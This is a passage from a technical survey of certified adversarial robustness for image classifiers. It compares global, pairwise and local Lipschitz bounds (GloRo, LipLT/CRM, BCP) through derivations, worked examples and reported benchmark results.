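The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. With row differences, this growth is manageable because all pairs share the bound on the earlier layers. Only the row distances, computed from WWᵀ, depend on the pair. The table assumes 1,000 features and four bytes per stored distance.

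| Classes | Unordered pairs | Storage | Multiplications for WWᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 180 bytes | 100 thousand |
| 200 | 19,900 | 80 kilobytes | 40 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2 megabytes | 1 billion |

During training, the weights change at every update, so the program has to recompute the distances each time. This takes about a billion multiplications, whereas a standard 50-layer residual network uses about four billion to classify one ImageNet photograph, and one update usually processes hundreds of photographs. Subtracting every pair of rows explicitly would be a poor method because the differences for 1,000 classes would fill about two gigabytes. Each training image requires only the distances from its own class to the others, so a batch of 256 images uses at most 256,000 distances.

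GloRo's measured training times are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, one pass through the data took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it took 40.3 seconds, compared with 10.7. GloRo took about 3.8 times as long as ordinary training on both datasets, although Tiny-ImageNet has more than 400 times as many class pairs. The networks and batch sizes differed, so this comparison is only rough. BCP, a method from Lee and colleagues that computes local bounds, took 799 seconds per pass on Tiny-ImageNet and used almost 70 times as much memory per image as GloRo.

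GloRo, using bounds stored after training, certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while BCP took 5.8 seconds. A method that repeated its calculation through the earlier layers for every class pair would lose this speed advantage, because 1,000 classes would require up to 499,500 calculations.

### How much of the gain comes from the pair bound

GloRo certified more images than the best earlier deterministic methods. At the usual test radii, it certified 62.8% of MNIST images against BCP's 47.9%, 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images against 51.3%, and 22.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images against 20.1%. BCP uses local bounds, the tighter kind, while GloRo uses a global one, so the type of bound alone cannot explain GloRo's lead. Leino and colleagues conclude that their loss is the better training objective.

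Part of the lead comes from the activation function. GloRo's networks used MinMax, which sorts each pair of neuron values from smaller to larger, while BCP's used ReLU. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 1, but Leino and colleagues report that MinMax improved GloRo substantially. With ReLU, GloRo still matched or beat the earlier methods.

None of the main experiments in the GloRo paper isolates the effect of the pair bound. Isolating it would take two training runs with the same network and loss, one using row differences and the other using √2 times the whole-network bound. Comparing GloRo with Lipschitz-margin training does not isolate it either, because GloRo also changed the loss and the activation function.

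The effect of EMMA is also hard to separate from that of the network design introduced with it, the Linear ResNet (LiResNet), which changes the residual block so that its Lipschitz bound is tighter. A conventional block has the bound 1 + B, where B bounds the Lipschitz constant of its nonlinear subnetwork. LiResNet replaces the subnetwork with a linear map M, so the block becomes the single linear map I + M, where I is the identity, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. For example, if M multiplies its input by −0.5, the conventional bound is 1.5, but the block halves every distance.

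Hu and colleagues' repository now lists 37.0% certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, and 38.3% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The rise from GloRo's 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet combines a different architecture with other changes to training, so it does not measure what pair bounds add. Training the same architecture with GloRo's loss and with EMMA would show the effect of penalizing all the rival classes, but it would not show the effect of the pair bound if both runs used row differences.

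There are still reasons to expect the pair bound to matter more with many classes. The two certificates agree on every pair only if all the last-layer rows are equally far apart, and 1,000 equally spaced points need at least 999 dimensions. In a network with 512 features, row differences must therefore give a strictly tighter bound for some pairs, though training with the whole-network bound may remove much of the looseness by penalizing any component the rows share. Row differences also let training place the rows for two similar dog breeds close together. A small logit gap between the breeds can then be enough for a certificate, because the gap closes slowly as the input changes.

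Leino and colleagues also measured how much a tighter global bound could raise the certified accuracy of an already trained network. The steepest slope they found in a search is a lower bound on the true global constant. It was 83% of the computed upper bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Using the lower bound in the certificate would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 58% to 64%. Such certificates would not be valid, but they indicate that without retraining, even an exact global constant could add only about six percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap between the two bounds was wider, but row differences can reduce only the last layer's share of it.

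## CRM and LipLT: bounding each logit difference through the whole network

Row differences do not change the product of the earlier layers' norms, which caused most of the lost radius in the ordinary MNIST network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured. In 2023, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues addressed this in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* by bounding each logit difference through every layer. Their bound, LipLT, is named after the loop transformation, a technique from control theory. They paired it with a training loss, CRM (certified radius maximization), that directly rewards larger certified radii.

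### Why multiplying layer norms loses information

The layer product also ignores which neurons can be active together. Huster, Chiang and Chadha showed this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* with the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the layer product is 2. The product is too large because it counts both neurons, although at most one is active for any x.

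Rearranging the network doesn't help, because Huster and colleagues prove that the layer product limits how much a ReLU network's slope can vary along a line through the input space. If the layer product is k, the sizes of all the changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends total at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. Every further bend adds to the total, so a long wave needs a large layer product even if its slope never exceeds 1.

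Their theorem measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate. They extend it to Euclidean length by claiming that a matrix's Euclidean norm never exceeds its norm under the first measure. The column (1, 1) is a counterexample, since its Euclidean norm is √2 and its other norm is 1. For networks with one hidden layer, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same minimum of 2 for |x| in Euclidean length.

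A penalty on the layer product therefore discourages bends as well as steep slopes. When Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST, strengthening the penalty improved the certificates up to a point, after which it only reduced accuracy. Much better certificates are possible in principle. Huster and colleagues also found that 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, so some function could certify all of these at a radius of about 2.

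One remedy is to bound two neighbouring layers together. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is linear, with matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. The largest norm over all choices of D is a valid Lipschitz bound, and for |x| it is exactly 1. But 500 neurons give 2⁵⁰⁰ choices of D, so the method that Huster and colleagues tested bounded the maximum with semidefinite programming, a computationally intensive kind of optimization.

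### Splitting each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder

LipLT gets a similar benefit from matrix norms alone. It starts by writing ReLU as a sum:

ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2

The first part is linear, so it can merge with the weight matrices on either side. The second part, |v|/2, has slope −½ or ½, so its Lipschitz constant is ½, half that of ReLU.

Take a network with one hidden layer, h(x) = G·ReLU(Wx). Substituting the sum gives

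h(x) = ½·GWx + ½·G|Wx|

where |Wx| means the absolute value of each entry. The first term has Lipschitz constant ½‖GW‖, and the second has at most ½‖G‖·‖W‖. Adding them gives the bound:

L ≤ (‖GW‖ + ‖G‖·‖W‖) / 2

This bound is the average of the layer product, ‖G‖·‖W‖, and the norm of the two matrices multiplied together, ‖GW‖. Since ‖GW‖ is never larger than ‖G‖·‖W‖, the bound is never worse than the layer product.

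For |x|, the product GW is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is exact. The bound is usually not exact. In the first section's example, one layer triples the first coordinate and the next triples the second, with a ReLU between them. The true constant is 3, the layer product is 9, and LipLT gives (3 + 9)/2 = 6. With one hidden layer, LipLT's bound is always at least half the layer product, because the sum includes half of that product.

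The LipLT bound also follows from the on/off patterns. Each diagonal entry of D is 0 or 1, which is ½ minus or plus ½, so GDW equals ½GW plus a term whose norm is at most ½‖G‖·‖W‖, whatever the pattern. In the Euclidean norm, LipLT is thus a looser version of the paired-layer bound that takes much less computation. Like that bound, it allows for patterns that no input can produce.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove the result for any activation that acts on each neuron separately and has slopes between α and β. They subtract a line of slope (α + β)/2, which leaves a remainder with Lipschitz constant (β − α)/2. This slope is the best choice for a layer without a skip connection (the path that adds the input back in a residual block). A residual block Hx + G·ReLU(Wx), where H is the skip connection's matrix, has the bound ‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖, so H and GW can partly cancel. The derivation covers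 ReLU, which CRM's networks use, but not MinMax, the activation in GloRo's networks, because MinMax sorts neurons in pairs.

### More than one hidden layer

For a deeper network, the same split applies at every ReLU. Let W₁, …, W_N be the weight matrices and let m_k bound the Lipschitz constant from the image to the output of linear layer k, before its ReLU. Then m₁ = ‖W₁‖, and for a network without skip connections

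m_k = ½‖W_k‖·m_{k−1} + ¼‖W_kW_{k−1}‖·m_{k−2} + … + (½)^{k−1}‖W_k⋯W₂‖·m₁ + (½)^{k−1}‖W_k⋯W₁‖

The last term covers the path that takes the linear part of every ReLU. Each of the others covers the paths whose most recent remainder was at a particular ReLU. Written out for three layers, the bound is

m₃ = ¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖)

Each of the four terms corresponds to one way of cutting the chain of matrices into blocks, and LipLT is their average. The layer product is the term with a cut at every ReLU, and no other term can exceed it. If the third layer in the numerical example repeats the first, the terms are 9, 9, 9 and 27. LipLT is then 13.5, half the layer product, while the true Lipschitz constant is 9.

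LipLT averages over the 2^{N−1} ways to cut a chain of N linear layers, so it can never fall below the layer product divided by 2^{N−1}. For eight layers, that divisor is 128. Combettes and Pesquet published the same average for networks without skip connections in 2020, as Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge. LipLT's recursion makes the average practical to compute because it avoids listing the terms individually.

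### The formula for one pair of logits

The difference between logits i and j is itself the output of a network. It has the same earlier layers, but its last weight matrix is the single row d = w_i − w_j. Applying LipLT to this network gives the pair bound:

L_ij = ½‖d‖·m_{N−1} + ¼‖dW_{N−1}‖·m_{N−2} + … + (½)^{N−1}‖dW_{N−1}⋯W₂‖·m₁ + (½)^{N−1}‖dW_{N−1}⋯W₁‖

All pairs use the same values m₁ to m_{N−1}, so only the norms that contain d change from pair to pair.

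A simpler bound uses LipLT only for the earlier layers and multiplies the result by the row distance, which gives m_{N−1}·‖d‖. The first term of L_ij is half of this, and the remaining terms add up to at most the other half. L_ij is therefore between 50% and 100% of the simpler bound, so following each pair through the whole network can at most double the certified radius. The gain from replacing the layer product with LipLT in the shared layers has no such limit, and it can be far larger in a deep network.

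### The smoothed certified radius

CRM adds the certified radius to the training loss. For an image of class y, let r_i = (z_y − z_i)/L_yi be the radius against rival i. The certified radius R is the smallest r_i, so its gradient involves only the true class and the binding class. Fazlyab and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

R_soft = −(1/t) · log( Σ over i ≠ y of e^{−t·r_i} )

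The loss is cross-entropy, minus λ·R_soft if the network classifies the image correctly and R is at most a cutoff r₀. The cutoff was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, each about 40% above the test radius.

R_soft never exceeds R and is at most log(K − 1)/t below it, where K is the number of classes. They set t to 5 for the ten-class datasets and 12 for Tiny-ImageNet, so the gap is at most about 0.44 in both cases. An image certified at the CIFAR-10 test radius of 0.14 can therefore have a negative R_soft. They use R_soft only for training and compute certificates from the exact minimum.

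In the gradient of R_soft, each rival has a weight proportional to e^{−t·r_i}. With t = 5, a rival whose radius is 0.2 larger than the smallest has 37% of the binding class's weight. EMMA also spreads its penalty over all the rivals, but scaling up the logits can lower EMMA's loss and does not change R_soft.

The reward weight λ needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, λ = 5 gave 82.9% clean accuracy but no certificates at the test radius, while certified accuracy was 64.2% at λ = 15 and 62.7% at λ = 20. Tiny-ImageNet had a similar threshold between λ = 100 and λ = 130. Training also had to begin with cross-entropy alone, for one pass through the data on MNIST and ten on the other datasets, because networks that started with the full loss learned poorly or not at all.

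### Average bounds for three kinds of pair bound

Fazlyab and colleagues computed three upper bounds for every pair of logits in their trained networks: √2 times the bound on the whole logit vector, the sum of the two single-logit bounds, and the direct bound on the difference. The table gives the averages over all pairs.

| Dataset | Method | √2·L | L_i + L_j | L_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layer product | 2,759.63 | 1,285.18 | 266.08 |
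| MNIST | LipLT | 419.83 | 212.68 | 64.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Layer product | 139.75 | 131.98 | 93.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipLT | 23.43 | 18.30 | 11.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Layer product | 2,057.00 | 485.62 | 313.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipLT | 60.37 | 14.77 | 9.46 |

With LipLT, √2·L is 6.5 times L_ij on MNIST, 2.1 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times on Tiny-ImageNet. The sum L_i + L_j is 3.3, 1.6 and 1.6 times L_ij on the same three datasets, respectively. Replacing the layer product with LipLT has a larger effect on the two harder datasets. It reduces L_ij by a factor of 4.2 on MNIST, 8.3 on CIFAR-10 and 33 on Tiny-ImageNet.

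In the layer-product figures, the three bounds differ only in how they treat the rows of the last layer, so their ratios also indicate how those rows are arranged. For ten rows of equal length, √2·L can be at most √5 ≈ 2.24 times L_i + L_j, and only when all the rows lie along one line. The MNIST ratio is 2.15, close to that maximum. L_ij is only about a fifth of L_i + L_j, so the rows must also point in nearly the same direction. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipLT reduces all three bounds by almost the same factor, between 32.9 and 34.1, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the earlier layers, which every pair shares.

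The certified radius is set by the rival class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to pair bound, so a bound that is 6.5 times smaller on average doesn't imply a radius 6.5 times larger. Suppose √2·L is 10 and an image has two rival classes, with pair bounds of 1 and 9. The average pair bound is 5, half of √2·L. If both logit gaps are 1, the whole-network radius is 0.1 and the pair radius is 1/9, only 11% larger. If the gaps are instead 1 and 9, respectively, the pair radius is 1, ten times the whole-network radius.

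These ratios also favour L_ij because the networks were trained on it. The CRM loss, like LMT++, lets the rows' shared component grow, while training on √2·L would discourage that growth and bring the two bounds closer together. The comparison between LipLT and the layer product has the same bias. On the MNIST network trained with LipLT, the layer product certified barely 1% of images at radius 1.58, while LipLT certified a large share. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the layer product instead, LipLT's average pair bound was only slightly smaller than the layer product's.

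### Certified accuracy

Their strongest baselines were the networks that Huang and colleagues trained with local bounds. On CIFAR-10, the strongest baselines also included AOL, a much larger 1-Lipschitz network with almost orthogonal layers. The table gives percentages of test images at the usual radii.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CRM | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
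| MNIST | Huang and colleagues | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CRM | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (Medium) | 71.1 | – | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CRM | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |

CRM's lead on MNIST is less certain than reported. Fazlyab and colleagues list GloRo at 50.1% and claim an improvement of 7.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, but Leino and colleagues had reported 62.8% for GloRo at the same radius. CRM's 63.37% is only about half a point higher. With the same loss settings, CRM scored 61.98% in its own sensitivity tests, slightly below GloRo's published result.

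The clearest support for the method comes from CIFAR-10, where CRM certified 64.16%, about 3.5 points more than the best listed network of similar size and slightly more than the much larger AOL network.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the certified accuracy of 17.98% is more than five points below the 23.4% of the best baseline in the paper's own table, although Fazlyab and colleagues call the result "on par with the state-of-the-art". A tighter bound could not have closed the gap for this network, because only 23.04% of the images withstood the PGD attack and certified accuracy cannot exceed that figure. The main problem was that training had reduced clean accuracy to 24%, compared with 36.9% for the baseline.

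Certified accuracy improved more that year from a better network design than from a better bound. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced EMMA and the Linear ResNet, reports certified accuracies of 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet at the same radius. Its linear residual blocks made much deeper networks trainable, so the comparison reflects network size as well as the choice of bound.

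#### Separating the loss, LipLT and the pair bounds

An ablation on CIFAR-10 varied the parts of CRM separately. Each entry is the certified accuracy, in percent, of one training run.

| Bound on each pair | LipLT, smoothed radius | LipLT, exact minimum | Layer product, smoothed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_ij | 64.2 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| L_i + L_j | 56.5 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| √2·L | 63.2 | 61.8 | 53.8 |

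LipLT made the largest difference. Combined with direct pair bounds and the smoothed radius, it raised certified accuracy by 9.5 points over the layer product. Clean accuracy also rose, from 62.3% to 74.8%, which fits the view that training with a loose bound flattens the function too much.

Direct pair bounds added only about one point over √2·L, even though L_ij was on average half as large in the trained CRM network. This gain is too small to trust from single runs, since changing the number of power-iteration rounds alone moved CRM's certified accuracy between 63.3% and 64.2%. Training can adapt to the whole-network bound by making the last layer's rows equally long and orthogonal, and then row differences offer no advantage. The ablation did not cover MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, where the average bounds differed more.

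The sum L_i + L_j did worst in every column. Training cannot remove its looseness in the same way, because ten rows cannot each point in the opposite direction to all the others.

The smoothed radius gained 1.5 points over the exact minimum when both used L_ij. Smoothing was not the only change, because the runs with the exact minimum also used a different, exponential penalty, which worked better for them. The CRM loss does not account for the lead over GloRo. With the layer product and direct pair bounds, a network trained with it certified 54.7%, less than the 58.4% that Leino and colleagues had reported, though their network used MinMax instead of ReLU.

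### The cost of bounding through all layers

The layer product needs one norm per layer, while LipLT needs the norm of every run of consecutive layers. A network with eight linear layers has 36 such runs. Multiplying convolution matrices together would be impractical, so Fazlyab and colleagues use power iteration, sending a vector forward through all the layers in a run and then backward. Long runs take more work than short ones: in the eight-layer network, sending one vector forward through every run takes 120 layer passes, compared with eight for the layer product. In general the total is N(N + 1)(N + 2)/6. (The closed formula in their appendix is slightly different and overcounts.)

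A graphics processor can do most of this work in parallel by batching the vectors of runs that pass through the same layer. The number of sequential steps then grows in proportion to depth, as it does for the layer product. In timing tests on networks with up to 15 layers, running time rose roughly linearly with depth and with the number of power-iteration rounds. All experiments used one Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. Training took 500 passes through the data on MNIST, 400 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on Tiny-ImageNet.

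The number of classes is a bigger obstacle. The published algorithm creates a separate vector for each pair of classes and sends all of them backward through the whole network. The number of vectors grows from 45 for ten classes to 19,900 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. After the first convolution of the paper's Tiny-ImageNet network, each vector has 262,144 entries, so storing all of them at four bytes per entry would take about 21 gigabytes for that layer alone.

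Fazlyab and colleagues avoided this on Tiny-ImageNet by using LipLT for the earlier layers and row differences for the last one, so their CRM result there does not test pair bounds traced through the whole network. They also suggest training on batches with fewer classes and computing bounds only for pairs within the batch. As described, this would omit rival classes that don't appear in the batch, but the certified radius also depends on their bounds.

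We can compute all the pair norms from one vector per class at each layer. Let a_i be row i of the product W_N⋯W_k, which we get by propagating the last-layer row w_i backward to layer k. Because these layers are linear, the vector for classes i and j is a_i − a_j. The identity that gives the last-layer row distances from WWᵀ therefore works at every layer, so the inner products of the K propagated rows give every pair norm there. The values m₁ to m_{N−1} don't depend on the pair, so these norms are the only pair-specific quantities needed for L_ij.

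For 200 classes, this replaces 19,900 vectors with 200. In the second convolution of the Tiny-ImageNet network, the backward pass would take about 28 billion multiplications instead of 2.8 trillion, and the inner products would add about 10 billion. Storage at the widest layer would fall from 21 gigabytes to 0.2. Subtracting large and almost equal inner products loses numerical precision, so if the rows are nearly identical, as in the MNIST network, it helps to subtract their average first.

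Fazlyab and colleagues' published pseudocode does not use this shortcut. They propose L_i + L_j as an alternative that takes less computation when there are many classes, but computing it already requires the same K propagated rows. Taking inner products would turn those rows into the tighter L_ij bounds with moderate extra computation.

Fazlyab and colleagues list very deep networks and large numbers of classes among the limits of their method. They also note that it requires tuning several settings by hand, and that a global Lipschitz constant can be too conservative for an individual image.

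## Box-constrained propagation: adding local intervals to a global bound

The bounds in the last three sections hold over the whole input space, so they don't reflect how the network behaves near a particular image. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) introduced box constraint propagation (BCP), which adds some of this local information with little extra computation. BCP keeps the layer-product bound for the layers before the last. It also computes an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take while the image stays within ε of the original.

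### Carrying a ball and a box through the network

At each layer, BCP computes a ball and a box that each contain every output a perturbation of length ε or less can produce. The ball is centred on the layer's output for the unaltered image, and the box consists of one interval per neuron. At the input, the ball has radius ε, and the box allows each pixel value to change by up to ε in either direction.

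Each linear layer multiplies the ball's radius by the layer's spectral norm, and a ReLU leaves the radius unchanged. The radius at any layer is therefore ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that point.

For the box, BCP computes two intervals for each neuron in the next linear layer. Let w be the neuron's row of weights and ρ the current radius of the ball.

- **From the ball:** by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the neuron's value moves by at most ‖w‖·ρ from its value at the unaltered image.
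- **From the box:** if the interval for input j has half-width r_j, the neuron's interval has half-width Σ|w_j|·r_j, centred on the value that the midpoints of the input intervals give. This calculation is called interval arithmetic.

Both intervals contain every value the neuron can reach, so BCP keeps only their overlap. (The printed formula swaps the maximum and minimum, which would give a wider interval, but the paper's text describes an intersection.) A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

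For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with weight 1, and the ball has radius 1. The ball limits the neuron's movement to about 1.41. If each input can move by 1, interval arithmetic gives a looser limit of 2. But if the second input comes from a ReLU whose input interval is entirely negative, that input is always 0, and interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1, which is tighter than the ball's.

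Only the box is local, because its intervals depend on the image while the ball's radius grows by the same factors for every image. BCP uses the ball to narrow the box at every layer but never uses the box to shrink the ball. It combines the two sets only once more, just before the last layer. Any looseness in the layer product therefore enlarges the ball and, through the limit ‖w‖·ρ, can widen the box too. Huang and colleagues later replaced the ball's global growth with local norms, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from BCP's 51.3% to 54.3% with the same layer sizes.

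### Finding the smallest logit gap

Let h be the features of the unaltered image, ρ the ball's radius there, and [l_j, u_j] the interval for feature j. For the true class y and a rival i, let c = w_y − w_i be the difference between their last-layer rows. The smallest logit gap that BCP cannot rule out is

min of c·p + b_y − b_i, over all p with ‖p − h‖ ≤ ρ and l_j ≤ p_j ≤ u_j for every j

BCP certifies the image at ε if this minimum is positive for every rival. Without the box, the minimum is at p = h − ρ·c/‖c‖, where the gap is ρ·‖c‖ smaller than at h. Requiring this smaller gap to be positive gives the row-difference certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The last step therefore already treats each class pair separately, although all pairs share the same ball and box.

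With the box included, Lee and colleagues find the minimum in a few steps:

1. Start at the ball's lowest point, h − ρ·c/‖c‖.
2. Move every coordinate that lies outside its interval to the nearest endpoint, and keep it there.
3. Stretch the other coordinates' displacement from h until the point is back on the surface of the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every coordinate lies in its interval.

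If step 2 has fixed every coordinate, the point is a corner of the box and the search ends. Each round fixes at least one more coordinate, so the search takes no more rounds than there are features. Stopping early is safe because each round gives the exact minimum for the limits imposed so far, and further limits can only raise it. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) pointed out that the problem also reduces to a search over a single number, t. The solution is h − t·c with each coordinate clipped to its interval, where t is the value that puts the clipped point at distance ρ from h.

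#### A two-dimensional example

An example network has two inputs and two classes. The first layer's weight matrix is the identity, so the features are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The two rows of the last layer's weight matrix differ by c = (3, 4), and the two biases differ by −3.5. The input (2, 0.6) has features (2, 0.6) and a logit gap of 6 + 2.4 − 3.5 = 4.9.

At ε = 1, the ball has radius 1. The intervals are [1, 3] and [−0.4, 1.6] before the ReLU, which raises the lower end of the second to 0. Each set has a different lowest point:

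| Set | Lowest point | Logit gap there |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1.4, −0.2) | −0.1 |
| Box | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Intersection | (1.2, 0) | 0.1 |

The intersection of the ball and the box certifies the input, although neither does so alone. The ball's lowest point has a negative second feature, which no ReLU can produce. The box's lowest corner is 1.17 from the centre, so it lies outside the ball. The search starts at (1.4, −0.2) and raises the second coordinate to 0. That coordinate is then 0.6 from its value at the centre, so the first can differ from its own by at most √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The result is exact in this case, because the input (1.2, 0) is at distance 1 and produces the features the search finds.

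The row-difference certificate alone gives a radius of 4.9/5 = 0.98. Repeating the BCP calculation at other values of ε certifies the input up to a radius of about 1.03. Below ε = 0.75, the box doesn't change the bound, because the point in the ball with the lowest margin is inside the box.

### When the box is narrow enough to matter

The box improves the certificate only if it excludes the ball's lowest point, where coordinate j has moved by ρ·|c_j|/‖c‖. In the CIFAR-10 networks with fully connected hidden layers, the last layer has 512 features, so if the entries of c are all the same size, each coordinate moves by ρ/√512, or about 4% of the radius. An interval can therefore be much narrower than the ball and still fail to improve the certificate.

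Lee and colleagues give two reasons in their supplement why the box should help. The first is that the box uses the length of each neuron's own row instead of the spectral norm of the whole matrix. This is often not enough by itself. If a layer has n neurons and its rows have equal length, each row is at least ‖W‖/√n long. The interval from the ball is then wide enough to contain the ball's lowest point whenever the entries of c are equal in size.

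The second reason, that the box removes the negative values a ReLU cannot output, is more important. A feature that is zero at the image cannot decrease, however wide its interval is. If coordinates blocked in this way account for a share s of the squared length of c, the largest possible drop in the logit gap is multiplied by √(1 − s).

Lee and colleagues found that, in their trained networks, adding the box reduced the worst-case drop in the logit gap by an average of 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. These averages cover all pairs of classes, including pairs without the true class, which do not affect the certificate. For blocked coordinates alone to produce these reductions, they would have to make up 71% of the squared length of c on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny-ImageNet. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that removing the box must loosen the bound, and asked for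 a comparison with interval bound propagation (IBP), which propagates only the box.

#### Input dimension and depth

The box at the input helps little for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the corners of a box with half-width ε are √3,072·ε ≈ 55ε from its centre. BCP can ignore this box at the first linear layer, because the box's bound, Σ|w_j|·ε, is never smaller than the ℓ2 ball's bound, ‖w‖·ε. IBP has to use the box, and it certified only 23.4% of CIFAR-10 images on the network where BCP certified 51.3%.

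The ball becomes useless when the attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. To contain the input box, the ball must reach its corners, so its radius is 55 times that amount. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, BCP certified a median of 24.2% of CIFAR-10 images over nine runs and IBP certified 23.7%, and the two methods' ranges overlapped.

In later layers, interval arithmetic gives a narrower interval than the ball only when few inputs vary or their intervals are narrow. The first fully connected layer of the six-convolution CIFAR-10 network has 4,096 inputs. If all the weights are equal in size and v inputs vary with half-width r, interval arithmetic is narrower only when v·r is below 64ρ. With r = ρ/10, this means at most 639 inputs can vary.

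Each further layer adds up more half-widths, so the intervals widen until the ball's limit of ‖w‖·ρ is the tighter bound. If the layer product is large, that limit is wide too, and few ReLUs have input intervals entirely below zero. The box then adds little beyond the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative.

Training can prevent this by keeping the norms small. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the layer product kept rising during ordinary training but fell during BCP training. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed penalizing the layer product directly and reported that the penalty makes the product a tight bound, which would reduce the need for a local correction.

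### Results and ablations from 2020

Lee and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of ordinary cross-entropy and the cross-entropy on BCP's worst-case logits, gradually increasing both ε and the weight λ on the worst-case term. The main baseline was CAP, a method by Wong, Kolter and colleagues that replaces the exact set of reachable outputs with a larger convex one. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at ε = 36/255.

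| Network | BCP | CAP | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutions, 3 fully connected layers | 63.9 / 49.6 | 60.1 / 50.3 | 56.5 / 37.2 |
| 6 convolutions, 2 fully connected layers | 65.7 / 51.3 | 60.1 / 50.9 | 63.1 / 38.1 |
| Wide residual network | 64.8 / 50.3 | 60.7 / 51.6 | 61.3 / 33.4 |

BCP's clean accuracy was 3.7 to 5.6 percentage points higher than CAP's, but it certified slightly fewer images on two of the three networks. Beyond the training radius, BCP's certified accuracy fell less than CAP's, which dropped sharply. BCP certified fewer images with the wide residual network than with the six-convolution network, even though the residual network had almost twice as many parameters.

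On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP reached 28.8% clean and 20.1% certified accuracy. Lee and colleagues described this as the first non-trivial deterministic result on the dataset for Euclidean perturbations. Lipschitz-margin training and IBP produced constant classifiers there, and CAP was too computationally demanding to run. GloRo overtook BCP on both datasets the following year using only a global bound.

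#### Training with and without the box

The lead over Lipschitz-margin training can't be credited to the box alone, because the training procedures also differed. A closer comparison trained the four-convolution network on CIFAR-10 with and without the box, at seven target radii from 30/255 to 42/255, and tested it at 36/255. Networks trained with the box had the better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. In a separate comparison, the layer product before the last layer was 17.2% larger with the box than without it, because the tighter worst-case logits let training keep a steeper function.

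The weight λ at the end of training had a large effect on what BCP could certify. These figures are averages over three four-convolution networks per setting, with the initial weight at 0.01:

| Final λ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 42.7 |
| 0.01 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 20.7 |

Resistance to the attack hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell by more than half. A high λ therefore helped mainly by making the network's robustness provable.

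#### Training time

On one Titan X graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with the four-convolution network took 8 seconds for ordinary training, 53 for BCP and 645 for CAP. With six convolutions, BCP took 56.5 seconds and CAP took 1,369. Lee and colleagues estimate that BCP needs about six times the computation of ordinary training, because it propagates the intervals alongside the image and runs power iteration.

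Training on Tiny-ImageNet took much more time and memory. One pass took 3,268 seconds with batches of five images, so the full 100 passes would take almost four days. Memory limits restricted training to one round of the search for the worst-case logits. Leino and colleagues later measured BCP's memory use at 12.7 megabytes per image on CIFAR-10 and 715 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 56-fold increase for images with four times as many pixels. Ordinary training used 6.7 megabytes per image on Tiny-ImageNet.

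## Local Lipschitz training: removing neurons that cannot change

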